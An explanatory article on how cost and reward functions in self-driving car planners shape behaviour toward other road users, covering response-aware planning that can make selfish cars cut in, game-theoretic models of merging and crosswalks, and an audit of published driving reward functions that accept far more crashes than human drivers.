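# Cost functions in self-driving cars and aggressive behaviour toward other road users

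## How a driving planner turns a cost function into behaviour

The planner is the part of a self-driving car's system that decides, several times a second, where the car will go over the next few seconds and how fast. Many planners generate several possible motions, score each one with a formula called a cost function, and choose the motion with the lowest score. The formula typically includes terms for safety, progress along the route and comfort. How the car treats other road users depends a good deal on whether the formula also includes a term for them.

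When a self-driving car has to move into a lane where a person is driving at the same speed, it can pull in ahead with a small gap, which makes the person brake, pull in ahead with a bigger gap, or slow down and go in behind. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) simulated this choice in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, using a one-tenth-scale road with both cars starting at the equivalent of about 31 km/h. A car whose cost function covered only its own safety, speed and comfort took the small gap, and the simulated human braked. When both cars started slightly faster, it still accelerated and cut in. A car whose cost function also included a courtesy term, which penalised inconvenience to the other driver, waited and went in behind.

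The first car cut in because doing so had the lowest total cost, and that total did not include the person's braking. Nobody had written a rule telling it to cut in. If a cost function counts only the car's own interests (a selfish cost), a planner that gets better at predicting and influencing people may find that it can lower its total cost by cutting in, squeezing through and refusing to yield. The questions are whether this happens outside one small simulation, whether it has happened on real roads, and what would prevent it.

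### From sensors to steering

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes each step of the classical design. Perception software turns raw sensor data into objects with positions and speeds. Prediction software forecasts where those objects will be over the next several seconds. The planner uses the forecast to choose a trajectory, which is a path with a time for each point, and a controller converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

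In a merge, a tight gap looks closed to the planner if it forecasts that the driver in the next lane will hold a steady speed whatever happens, but open if it forecasts that the driver will slow down for a car that moves over.

*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a research planner with two components that each propose a trajectory. The first generates 15 candidates by combining five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, with three lane positions (the centre and a metre to either side), and proposes the one that scores best. The second is a neural network. A checker then rejects any proposal that it predicts will lead to an at-fault collision within two seconds, meaning one attributable to the car rather than to someone running into it. If both proposals pass, a scoring formula chooses between them. If neither does, the car brakes hard.

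The car carries out only the beginning of the winning plan, then replans with fresh sensor data. The simulated car in the merge planned ten steps of a tenth of a second each and executed only the first before replanning. A more realistic case is TreeIRL, a planner from the robotaxi developer Motional. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (*TreeIRL*, 2025) tested it over more than 500 miles of autonomous driving around Las Vegas. It looks eight seconds ahead and aims to replan at least ten times a second. With five possible changes of acceleration at each of 16 half-second steps, it could consider about 150 billion sequences, but it explores only a few hundred branches and keeps 100 candidates.

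Replanning lets a car start to edge over, check whether the other driver slows, and then finish or abandon the merge. If that driver's braking holds up a line of traffic half a minute later, the delay cannot affect the score of a plan that covers only eight seconds.

### Weights as prices

In its simplest form the cost of a plan is a weighted sum:

$$C(\text{plan}) = w_1 f_1(\text{plan}) + w_2 f_2(\text{plan}) + \dots + w_n f_n(\text{plan})$$

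Each *f* is a feature, a measurable property of the plan, and each *w* is its weight. The selfish car in the merge had features for the gap between its speed and the speed limit, jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt), how fast it turned the wheel, its distance from the target lane and its closeness to surrounding cars. Many planners add a large penalty for a collision.

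The weights in a cost function determine how much of one thing the planner will give up for another. Tomov and colleagues published the full formula that TreeIRL uses to search for candidate trajectories, so readers can calculate these trade-offs. At each half-second step, the formula adds 0.1 to the cost for every metre per second between the car's speed and the limit, and subtracts 0.2 if the car is within half a metre per second of the limit. It also adds ten times the square of the distance, in metres, by which the car intrudes on a two-metre buffer behind the vehicle ahead.

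Suppose the speed limit is 15 metres per second (54 km/h). Driving at 10 instead of 15 adds 0.7 to the cost of each half-second step, and so does sitting 26 centimetres inside the buffer. The slower step leaves the car 2.5 metres further back, a distance it would cover in a sixth of a second at the limit. The formula therefore counts losing a sixth of a second as equally bad as spending half a second 26 centimetres too close. The weights set this trade-off whether or not anyone considered it. If the weight on clearance were quadrupled, the same delay would be as bad as spending half a second only 13 centimetres too close.

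The weights affect the planner's choice only through their ratios. *Mosaic* gives time to collision a weight of 7, progress 5 and comfort 2. Time to collision is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing, so a 12-metre gap closing at 4 metres per second gives three seconds. *Mosaic*'s score rises with time to collision up to three seconds and then stays flat. Each extra second up to that point adds just under half as much as a full progress score.

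In easy traffic the weights may hardly matter. When Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled the two larger ones, their result on a standard benchmark moved by at most 0.33 points out of 100. But that benchmark is a poor place to look for conflict between road users. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, argue that a planner can nearly solve it by following its lane and checking for collisions. They also provide a better demonstration of what weights do. They trained a single neural network in simulation by self-play, in which copies of one policy serve as each other's traffic, and fed it the settings of its own reward as an input. Changing those settings gave them three drivers from the same network:

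| Setting | Aggressive | Normal | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above which a penalty applies (m/s) | 45 | 20 | 10 |
| Time to collision below which a penalty applies (s) | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| Weight on a collision | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Weight on harsh acceleration and jerk | 0 | 0.015 | 0.033 |

They then altered the normal driver one setting at a time, with modest effects. Cutting the collision weight to a tenth raised the driver's rate of at-fault collisions from 3.7% to 4.9%. Removing the penalty for short times to collision had nearly the same effect and made the car 0.74 metres per second faster on average.

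If a cost function has no term for an outcome, that outcome in effect has a weight of zero. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes such a function as indifferent to the outcome, meaning that it does not distinguish between plans that differ only in that respect. The paper's list of what driving should be judged on includes the effects on pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars.

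TreeIRL's formula gives zero weight to braking by the driver behind. It adds 3.2 per step for discomfort when the car itself brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but nothing when the driver behind has to brake that hard, because it covers only the car and whatever is directly ahead. This simplification is defensible for TreeIRL, since it follows a lane and does not merge, and a separate scorer trained on human driving makes the final choice. In a merge, the same omission would leave out the person who has to make room.

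A selfish cost function can still include a term for other vehicles. Sun and colleagues penalised their merging car for being close to other vehicles, which gives the person in the next lane some protection as a side effect. But the penalty shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 with each further unit of distance, so it is close to zero once the gap is comfortable for the merging car, however hard the driver behind has to brake to preserve that gap.

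### Where the objective comes from

Some systems use a reward function instead of a cost function. Knox and colleagues point out that a reward function is a cost function with the sign reversed, since motion planning minimises a cost and reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, maximises a reward. Leaving something out of a reward function does the same harm as leaving it out of a cost function.

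Engineers still write cost functions by hand. *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a planner whose hand-designed cost function includes a term for the probability of collision. A large language model retunes the function's weights when the scene changes or a new request arrives, but it may not change one very heavy penalty for plans above a set collision risk.

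Inverse reinforcement learning infers a cost function from recorded human driving. It assumes that drivers behave roughly as if they were minimising some unknown cost, and searches for the weights that make their recorded driving most probable. Sun and colleagues fitted weights in this way to 100 lane changes on a Californian motorway, and TreeIRL's final scorer learned from 1,360 hours of expert driving. When the cost is a weighted sum, the method can only set weights on the features that someone has supplied. If none of them measures the braking of the driver behind, the method can't assign that braking a weight, however much data it has. Sun and colleagues also caution that a faithful model of how people drive may not be what anyone wants a car to optimise.

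Imitation learning needs no formula for good driving, because training penalises the neural network only for departing from what human drivers did. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit this approach with natural-looking merging and yielding, since the network learns unwritten conventions. It also learns human bad habits and does poorly in situations that are rare in the data. Developers therefore commonly follow it with reinforcement learning, which reintroduces an explicit objective. For this second stage, Nebot and Berrio Perez list rewards for larger safety margins, smoothness and fewer human interventions, though they also mention rewarding correct yielding.

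Companies now mix these methods. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla replaced thousands of lines of hand-written driving code in its driver-assistance software in 2024 with a single neural network that turns camera images into vehicle controls. Motional describes its next-generation planner as a learned generator and ranker, trained partly with reinforcement learning. Aurora's *AI Alignment* describes a similar split in the company's self-driving system, where one component proposes many behaviours and another ranks them. Aurora's *AI Transparency* says the company has for years used methods on the road that include inverse reinforcement learning and learning from human preferences.

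In Waymo's robotaxis, a learned model generates the trajectories. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training this model in simulation with rewards and penalties, and using a separate onboard layer to verify its output. A second model, the Critic, looks for bad driving on the road and in simulation. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists safety, compliance with traffic law, smooth turns and comfortable braking as examples of what the Critic judges. The list doesn't mention braking forced on other drivers, but this is weak evidence that Waymo ignores it, because the list is only illustrative and Waymo also collects feedback from the communities where it drives. Neither post gives the rewards or their weights.

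### Assertive or aggressive

Aggressive behaviour is driving that gains time by putting others at risk, making them brake hard or delaying them, even if no collision follows. Assertive behaviour is taking a gap or right of way one is entitled to without undue hesitation. Self-driving cars need to be somewhat assertive. In one scene from Distelzweig and colleagues, a simulated cautious driver waited at the entrance to an intersection for the whole run, although the human driver in the original recording had gone straight across.

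Telling the two apart starts with measurement: how big a gap the car left, what the time to collision was, how hard someone else had to brake, and how much later they arrived than they would have done otherwise. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a simple formula for car-following that researchers widely use to control simulated traffic, gives a feel for the braking:

$$\text{acceleration} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4 - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

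Here *v* is the driver's speed, *v₀* their preferred speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead, *s\** their desired gap and *a* their maximum acceleration. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, the desired gap is a fixed minimum plus the distance covered in a set time. Distelzweig and colleagues use a minimum of 1 metre, a time of 1.5 seconds, a preferred speed of 15 metres per second and a maximum acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. At 10 metres per second, this driver wants a gap of 16 metres. If a car merges ahead at the same speed and leaves that gap, the driver slows at a barely noticeable 0.2 metres per second squared, but if it leaves only 9 metres, the driver brakes at about 2.4 metres per second squared.

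Time to collision would miss this, because the two vehicles are moving at the same speed and the gap is not closing. It becomes informative if the merging car comes in 3 metres per second slower, since the 9-metre gap would then close in three seconds. The IDM is limited in a different way, because it assumes that a driver always gives way to whatever appears in front. A real driver might not have seen the merging car, or might speed up to shut it out.

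Published thresholds do not settle whether the nine-metre merge is aggressive. The comfort limits that Tomov and colleagues apply, which come from expert human driving, allow braking of up to 4.05 metres per second squared, while Distelzweig and colleagues count anything above 3 as a violation. The braking of the driver behind would be within both limits, but both are meant for judging the tested car's own ride. In dense traffic, a car that merged only when it could leave 16 metres might never get in. The vocabulary is also unsettled, as Distelzweig and colleagues attribute the high collision rate of their "aggressive" driver to its preference for "assertive" manoeuvres.

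Whether a manoeuvre is aggressive depends on who has right of way as well as on who has to brake. In another scene that Sun and colleagues simulated, the selfish car turns left across the path of an oncoming human driver, who has to brake. Most people would call that aggressive. But if the turning car had a green arrow, and every speed and distance stayed the same, the human driver would have been about to run a red light.

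## Theory: why better planning can make a selfish car more aggressive

Suppose two self-driving cars have the same selfish cost function and differ only in how they predict the driver in the next lane. One treats that driver as a moving obstacle, forecasting a single trajectory, often at a steady speed, and planning around it. The other has a response-aware planner, which predicts how the driver would react to each motion the car might make and uses those predictions to choose a motion. This difference alone can make the second car cut in where the first would wait.

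For example, a car that has to change lanes can cut in close ahead of another driver, merge ahead with a larger gap, or wait and go in behind. Its cost function adds up its own delay and its own risk, and the risk depends on what the other driver does.

| Invented costs to the car | Cut in | Larger gap | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 1 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Risk if the driver holds speed | 20 | 6 | 0 |
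| **Total if the driver holds speed** | 21 | 8.5 | 5 |
| Risk if the driver brakes | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Total if the driver brakes** | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The moving-obstacle planner predicts that the driver will hold a steady speed, compares costs of 21, 8.5 and 5, and waits. The response-aware planner predicts that the driver will brake if the car moves over, compares costs of 2, 3 and 5, and cuts in. Both planners give the car's own safety the same weight. The response-aware planner cuts in because the predicted braking removes most of the danger and its cost function doesn't count the braking as a cost.

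Cutting in beats taking the larger gap by only 1. The car would still cut in to save that 1, however hard this made the driver brake, even if taking the larger gap would hardly affect them.

### Why the car becomes the leader

Write *u_R* for the car's planned steering and acceleration over the next few seconds, *u_H* for the human driver's, and *C_R* and *C_H* for their two cost functions. A moving-obstacle planner fixes a forecast of *u_H* and minimises *C_R* against it. Sun and colleagues set out the response-aware version in two steps:

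$$g(u_R) = \arg\min_{u_H} C_H(u_R, u_H)$$

$$u_R^* = \arg\min_{u_R} C_R(u_R, g(u_R))$$

The first line gives the human's predicted best response, which is whatever minimises the human's own cost given what the car does. In the second line, the planner chooses the car's motion, assuming the human will respond that way. The planner therefore contains an estimate of how much the driver dislikes braking, but a selfish cost function leaves that dislike out of the car's score, so the planner uses the estimate only to forecast whether the driver will brake.

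A little calculus isolates what has changed. If the car alters its plan slightly, its cost changes by

$$\frac{dC_R}{du_R} = \frac{\partial C_R}{\partial u_R} + \frac{\partial C_R}{\partial u_H}\,\frac{dg}{du_R}$$

The first term on the right-hand side is the direct effect of the car's own motion. The product after it is the effect through the other driver, which is how much the car's motion changes their response multiplied by how much that response changes the car's cost. A moving-obstacle planner treats the response as fixed, so its product is zero. When edging over makes the other driver slow down, and this makes the merge safer, the product lowers the cost of edging over.

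Game theorists call this arrangement a leader-follower or Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move and chooses the best response. Real drivers influence each other, so a full model would have to work out how the car responds to the human's response to the car, and so on. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (Lazar, Chandrasekher and colleagues, 2018) avoids this endless chain by using the leader-follower form, with the car moving first. Sun and colleagues likewise assume that the human only responds and never tries to influence the car.

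The simplification gives the car the stronger position. A real driver might speed up to close the gap and make the merging car give up, but the modelled driver has no reason to try this because it takes the car's plan as fixed. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) objects to this, and adds that the human would have to see or exactly predict the car's future trajectory, which it calls "hardly realistic" beyond very short horizons. It instead models mutual influence in a simplified long-term planner, which guides a detailed short-term one.

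*Resolving Conflict in Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving* (2020) argues that the roles of leader and follower are ambiguous in ordinary traffic, so the assumptions behind a Stackelberg game do not always hold. In the invented example, if the driver also acts as leader and expects the car to yield, neither gives way and the car incurs a cost of 21 instead of the 2 it predicted.

The review *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022) discusses making the human the leader instead, because people may have less information and slower reactions than the car. As the follower, the car takes the driver's steady speed as given and waits, even with the same selfish cost function. More recent work tries to infer the roles. *Planning Persuasive Trajectories Based on a Leader-Follower Game Model* (2025) lets them adapt so that the planner can predict whether a person intends to go ahead or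 yield. The planner then tries to influence that intention.

### Behaviour that nobody programmed

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built a planner of this kind and observed what it did. They modelled the car and one human driver as a single system in which the car's actions change both its own position and the human's next action. They approximated the human as an optimal planner and inferred the human's reward function by inverse reinforcement learning. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, by Sadigh, explains that the data came from people driving in a simulator and that the hand-written features included distance to lane boundaries and other cars. The researchers assumed that people are noisily optimal, meaning they usually pick good actions but sometimes worse ones.

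The car then maximised its own reward, given the human response it predicted. It merged in front of a human to make them slow down or to reach its own goal sooner. It blocked two lanes so that the person behind would move to a third. At an intersection it backed up slightly, which got the other driver to go first. None of these manoeuvres was hand-coded as a signalling strategy. In a poster on the work, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues compared the two kinds of planner. The car that treated the human as a moving obstacle merged behind them, while the car that predicted the human's response merged ahead, expecting them to brake.

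"Unprogrammed" needs qualifying, because researchers in this line of work sometimes put the effect on the human into the car's reward, as Lazar and colleagues say of getting a person to change lanes. The optimiser then only has to find a way to produce that effect. The merge that the car makes to reach its own goal sooner is better evidence for the argument about selfish costs, since it requires no reward for slowing anyone down. The same method can also produce a manoeuvre that most drivers would find polite, such as backing up at the intersection.

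Sadigh and colleagues also ran a user study in which people drove the other car. Their results suggest that the planner could change people's behaviour in the ways it had planned. This supports the central assumption that real people respond to such a car roughly as the model predicts. But the study did not measure how often a car would use this influence in traffic. Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, count this research among engineering work that has at best shown such controllers to be feasible with real people, without testing them in rigorous behavioural experiments.

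In a later paper, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) report that the response-aware car is more efficient than one that treats people as moving obstacles. They also reward the car for reducing its uncertainty about the other driver's style or attention, as well as for reaching its goal, so it inches forward at an intersection to find out whether it can go. The other driver may have to slow down even if the car then lets them pass.

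Sadigh describes the resulting behaviour as "more assertive, more efficient, and in many settings safer". Anca Dragan co-wrote both the 2016 work and the paper in which Sun and colleagues observed that planners go from too conservative to too aggressive as they improve. Both descriptions can be accurate because they are based on different standards for judging the same manoeuvres.

Lazar and colleagues used the same nested calculation for a public purpose, rearranging traffic so that self-driving cars could travel close together and free up road space. In one example, a car slows down in front of a human driver so that the driver becomes impatient and changes lanes. They acknowledge that optimising the car's reward can implicitly "manipulate" the human. The calculation takes so much computation that each car accounts for its influence on only one person and treats everyone else's actions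 as fixed. If that person's braking forces a third driver to brake, the planner does not predict it.

### A driver who might not brake

So far the driver in the invented example either certainly brakes or certainly does not. Let *q* be the probability that the driver fails to brake. The expected costs are then:

- cut in: 21*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 19*q*
- larger gap: 8.5*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 + 5.5*q*
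- wait: 5

Cutting in has the lowest cost while 2 + 19*q* is below 3 + 5.5*q*, which holds up to a *q* of about 7%. From there to about 36% the larger gap has the lowest cost, and above 36% the car waits. The car does not need to be certain that the driver will cooperate, since it still cuts in at a *q* of 5%, when one driver in twenty will not make room.

Putting more weight on the car's own risk helps up to a point. If the weight doubles, the car cuts in only when *q* is below about 2%. If it rises tenfold, the car waits even when the other driver is certain to brake, because the small remaining risk now outweighs any delay. This protects the other driver only by making the car too cautious to use a gap that the driver is willing to give it.

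Better prediction also lets a planner tell which drivers will brake. If one driver in five will not brake and the planner can't identify which, *q* is 20% and it takes the larger gap every time, at an average cost of 4.1. With a predictor that identifies each driver's type correctly, it cuts in on the four who will brake and takes the larger gap with the fifth. Its average cost falls to 2.6, and its average risk halves from 1.6 to 0.8. The car is now safer by its own measure, but it treats most drivers worse, specifically those who reliably make room.

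### Better search, better prediction and longer training

The claim that "better optimisation" makes selfish cars aggressive runs together several kinds of improvement, and they don't all have this effect.

Better search means finding a lower-cost plan with the same cost function and the same forecast. It would not make the moving-obstacle car in the example cut in. That planner already compares every available option, and adding more ways to cut in would not help while it predicts that the other driver will never slow down. Search matters once the forecast includes the driver's reaction. Practical planners such as TreeIRL examine only a tiny fraction of the possible plans, so a response-aware planner with a weak search might miss the tight merge that would have scored best.

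The argument depends on better prediction of how the driver will respond to the car's actions. Even a perfect forecast of what the driver would do if left alone does not include that response. More accurate prediction can also make the car less aggressive. In the example, if a planner that assumed every driver brakes is corrected to account for the one in ten who does not, the car switches from cutting in to leaving the larger gap.

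With longer training, a neural network can learn that other drivers will make room for the car, even if nobody writes down a model of human behaviour. A network trained by reinforcement learning repeats actions that earned reward, so if simulated drivers brake whenever the car cuts in, it can learn to rely on their braking. In log replay simulations, other road users repeat recorded movements regardless of what the car does, so with more training the network should learn that cutting in leads to collisions. If the traffic is controlled by the IDM, which always gives way, the network may instead learn to expect more cooperation than real drivers offer.

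### A missing cost and a mistaken forecast

The same aggressive merge can result from two different faults. Suppose the planner correctly estimates *q* at 2%. Cutting in has an expected cost of 2.38, compared with 3.11 for the larger gap, so it is the right choice under the car's cost function. More data on human drivers would only confirm that choice. The fault is that the cost function leaves out the burden that braking places on the other person, and correcting it requires changing the objective or limiting what the car may do.

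If the planner still estimates *q* at 2% but the true figure is 30%, it calculates the same expected cost of 2.38 and cuts in. The actual average cost is 7.7, compared with 4.65 for the larger gap. This fault also hurts the car, so a developer who cared only about the car's own safety and progress would still want to fix it. Better data on drivers would help.

A strong optimiser makes forecasting errors worse because it selects for them. Suppose every merge has a true cost of 5, and the planner's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 (again, invented numbers). If the planner compares 10 merges, its lowest estimate will on average be about 3.5. If it compares 100, the lowest will be about 2.5, though the true cost is still 5. In traffic, the plan that looks best will tend to be one where the model overestimates how willing people are to make room.

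Such errors can come from the interaction itself. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (Wang, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) simulated a human driver who wanted to travel at 25 metres per second and was following a self-driving car, with both starting at 20. A version of the car that only watched the driver estimated after 50 seconds that the driver wanted to go 19.86 metres per second, which was roughly the driver's current speed. A version that varied its own speed to test the driver's reactions estimated 23.56. The passive car had treated the speed the driver settled for behind it as the speed the driver wanted. A planner that learns from drivers who have braked for it could make a similar mistake about how much they mind.

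### The case for counting on other people

A car that never expects other road users to make room can get stuck indefinitely. Beside a continuous stream of traffic, the moving-obstacle planner predicts that each approaching driver will hold a steady speed, so it minimizes its cost function by waiting. A few seconds later it replans and gets the same result. Each plan counts only the delay within its own short horizon, so the planner never counts enough delay to make the car go.

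*Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes this as the "freezing robot" problem for robots moving through crowds. The robot predicts where each person might go, and the further ahead it looks, the wider the range of possible positions becomes. In a dense enough crowd, these ranges cover every way forward, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that the robot can freeze even when it predicts every person's path perfectly, so better predictions of each individual may not be enough. For example, people walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap on their current paths, although they would part to let the robot through.

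Trautman's solution was to predict the robot's and the people's movements jointly, assuming that they all cooperate to avoid collisions. He tested it in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs across the planners he compared. At nearly one person per square metre, his best planner did about as well as a human operating the robot remotely. A planner that didn't model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as his best one. Evasion can also be unsafe. In one run, the robot hit a wall while making way for people.

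These results are strong evidence that a robot in a crowd needs a model of how people respond. They apply less strongly to cars, because mistakes between a slow indoor robot and a pedestrian are less dangerous than mistakes between two cars. Trautman's model also differs from a leader-follower game in that everyone makes room, including the robot.

Another objection, based on the game of chicken used in economics, is that people will learn to take advantage of a car that always yields. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game to a pedestrian and a car at a crosswalk. The costs below are invented to fit the paper's account. The pedestrian's cost is listed first and the car's second, and lower is better.

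| | Car yields | Car drives on |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian crosses** | 0, 2 | 1000, 100 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | 2, 2 | 2, 0 |

The pedestrian does best by crossing if the car is going to yield and by waiting if it is going to drive on. Likewise, the car does best by driving on if the pedestrian is going to wait and by yielding if the pedestrian is going to cross. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side could do better by changing its choice alone. In one the pedestrian goes first, and in the other the car does. Which one occurs depends on what each side believes about the other.

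A pedestrian has to allow for the chance that a human driver is drunk or distracted. If there is a 1% chance that the driver will not stop, crossing has an expected cost of 10 and waiting costs 2, so the pedestrian waits. If a self-driving car fails to stop only once in 10,000 times, crossing has an expected cost of 0.1, so the pedestrian crosses. With these numbers, the pedestrian crosses when the chance of the car not stopping is below 0.2%. Millard-Ball's *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) concludes that pedestrians could cross "with impunity", given enough braking distance, and that self-driving cars would be slow in dense cities as a result.

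Whether this counts as exploitation depends on who had the right of way. Millard-Ball notes that on most streets pedestrians now invariably yield to cars, even where the law gives them priority, because they have far more to lose. A car that reliably stopped for them there would only be giving them the priority they already have by law.

Millard-Ball's analysis also supports the worry about selfish cars. A pedestrian who crosses because the car will stop uses the same logic as a response-aware planner that cuts in because the driver will brake. He raises the possibility that self-driving cars will cut in front of one another, relying on the other car to yield, and make congestion worse.

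The frozen robot and the crosswalk game are good reasons to avoid planners that ignore people's reactions or always give way, but they do not justify leaving other people's costs out of the objective. A planner can predict that a driver will brake and still count the braking against the plan. The harder part of the objection is deterrence. If pedestrians know that a car will never hit them, they will always go first unless something else discourages them from stepping out. A late, hard stop that frightened them might do that, but it would itself be aggressive.

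### How large the effect is

Theory predicts the direction of the effect and the conditions under which it holds, but the size of the effect depends on values that have to be measured. Camara (2020) describes a more detailed version of the crosswalk game, called sequential chicken, in which two road users approach an unsigned crossing step by step and signal only through their positions. The model leaves how much the players value time and avoiding a collision as free parameters, which researchers have investigated by asking people to play the game as a board game. One study, *Driver Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium*, suggests that people may not play the equilibrium at all.

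The response function *g* is just as uncertain. Zgonnikov and colleagues had 19 people in a driving simulator decide whether to turn left in front of an oncoming self-driving car that had the right of way. People were more likely to turn when the car slowed for a second and then returned to its original speed. When it sped up for a second and then returned to its original speed, the researchers found no evidence of an effect, although two seconds of acceleration did make people less likely to turn. A planner that assumed any acceleration deters people would have been wrong about the short burst.

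Production cars are harder to assess because companies rarely publish their cost-function weights, and a separate safety check or a component trained on human driving may block a merge that the cost function favours. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (Scarì, Siebinga and Zgonnikov, 2025) finds that most research on new planners judges them only on performance measures such as collision avoidance and lane keeping. These measures omit the harm of making other drivers brake, so the car that learned to cut in on only the four drivers who would brake would count as an improvement.

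## Audits of published reward functions

Academic researchers usually publish at least part of their reward functions, so anyone can work out which kinds of driving score highest. Knox and colleagues did this for 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they could find at the leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from venues that specialise in driving. They examined ten closely and had to write to the researchers, because only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward, time step, discounting and the events that ended a drive.

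Those ten papers appeared between 2017 and 2020, and one of them used a car trained in a racing game. The audit therefore provides evidence about how researchers design rewards, but little about commercial cars, whose reward functions are rarely public.

The audit applies eight "sanity checks". Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a flaw, while failing any of the others is a warning.

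| Check | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | Rewarding a way of driving as well as its outcome, with no guarantee that this is harmless |
| Preference order | Scoring one drive above another that people agree is better |
| Risk tolerance | Accepting more crashes than people would |
| Loopholes | Rewarding bad behaviour that a car can learn |
| Missing attributes | Leaving out an outcome that matters |
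| Redundant attributes | Counting the same outcome twice |
| Trial and error | Tuning the reward until the trained car drives well |
| Incomplete description | Publishing only part of the problem the car had to solve |

### Rewarding habits

Reward shaping adds rewards for behaviour that usually accompanies good driving, so that an untrained system can start learning before it ever reaches a destination. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 papers used reward shaping, and thought two more arguably did. Typical terms penalised the car for straying from the centre of its lane, changing lanes or turning the wheel.

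Such habits can work against other people. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Some terms concerned other road users more directly. One paper rewarded overtaking, another penalised delay in entering an intersection when it was the car's turn at a stop sign, and a third penalised having the turn signal on.

Some shaping methods come with a proof that the extra rewards don't change the best policy. Of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely, eight used shaping, but none of those eight discussed such a guarantee.

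### Crashing or staying parked

Knox and colleagues checked preference order by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presumed that everyone would prefer the parked car. They could score both cases under nine of the ten reward functions, and the crash scored higher under seven of those nine.

One of the seven reward functions came from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that many researchers use. It gave the car 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of speed gained. It took away 2 points for moving fully into the opposite lane and 0.00002 for total collision damage. The direct penalty for wrecking the car therefore equalled the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Knox and colleagues calculated that a car that crashed halfway through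 a one-kilometre trip would score 501, against 0 for staying parked.

A crash also ended the drive, so the car lost the points it would have earned on the remaining 500 metres. A car that could finish safely would score more by finishing, at 1,003. A trained car rarely has to choose between parking and crashing, but comparing the two shows how small the penalty for a crash is relative to the reward for progress. The same ratio determines how much risk is worth taking to save time.

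### How many crashes a reward accepts

Suppose staying parked scores 0, a successful trip scores *S* and a trip that ends in a crash scores −*K*. If the car succeeds with probability *p*, driving and parking have the same expected score when

$$pS - (1-p)K = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{K}{S}$$

The ratio *p*/(1 − *p*) is the number of successful trips for each crash. A successful trip covers the full length *L*, and Knox and colleagues assume that a crash happens halfway, so at break-even

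$$\text{kilometres per collision} = \left(\frac{K}{S} + 0.5\right)L$$

A car that drives further than this between collisions scores better by driving than by staying parked.

If a reward function gives +1 for arriving and −1 for crashing, a car that crashes once every 1.5 trip lengths scores the same as one that never moves. For 10-kilometre trips, this break-even point is one crash every 15 kilometres. Newer rewards can have break-even points in the same range. Distelzweig and colleagues used two fixed rewards in 2026. The simpler one gives 2 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.5 for a collision, so it breaks even at 0.75 trip lengths per collision if each trip has one goal and a collision counts once. The other subtracts 3 for a collision, which raises the break-even point to 2 trip lengths if its smaller terms are ignored.

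Human drivers crash far less often than any of the nine reward functions allowed. The strictest allowed a crash every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimated that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of a legally drunk American driver aged 16 or 17, whose risk they took to be 37 times that of a sober driver of the same age. Those ratios imply the distances below, from which the formula gives the penalty needed.

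| Standard | Kilometres per collision | Penalty needed if a 10 km trip earns +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of +1 and −1 | 15 | 1 |
| Drunk driver aged 16–17 | about 2,000 | about 200 |
| Sober driver aged 16–17 | about 75,000 | about 7,500 |

The human figures are rough because they come from crashes that US police recorded in 2014 and 2015, which leaves out many minor collisions. Drivers in their fifties have the fewest crashes per kilometre, and matching their rate would require an even larger penalty.

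None of the nine reward functions required a car to drive as safely as the drunk teenager. The strictest came from LeTS-Drive, a 2019 planner for driving through crowds, which deducts 1 point per second and many more for a collision. Over a 40-metre trip, success scores about −31, sitting still until time runs out scores −120, and crashing halfway scores about −2,342. Knox and colleagues print −516 for the crash, but their final result matches −2,342. Driving and sitting still score the same on average at about 25 successful trips per crash, or 1.02 kilometres per collision. The very short trips account for much of the gap with human drivers. If the same ratio applied to 10-kilometre trips, the car could still crash every 256 kilometres, about an eighth of the drunk teenager's distance per collision.

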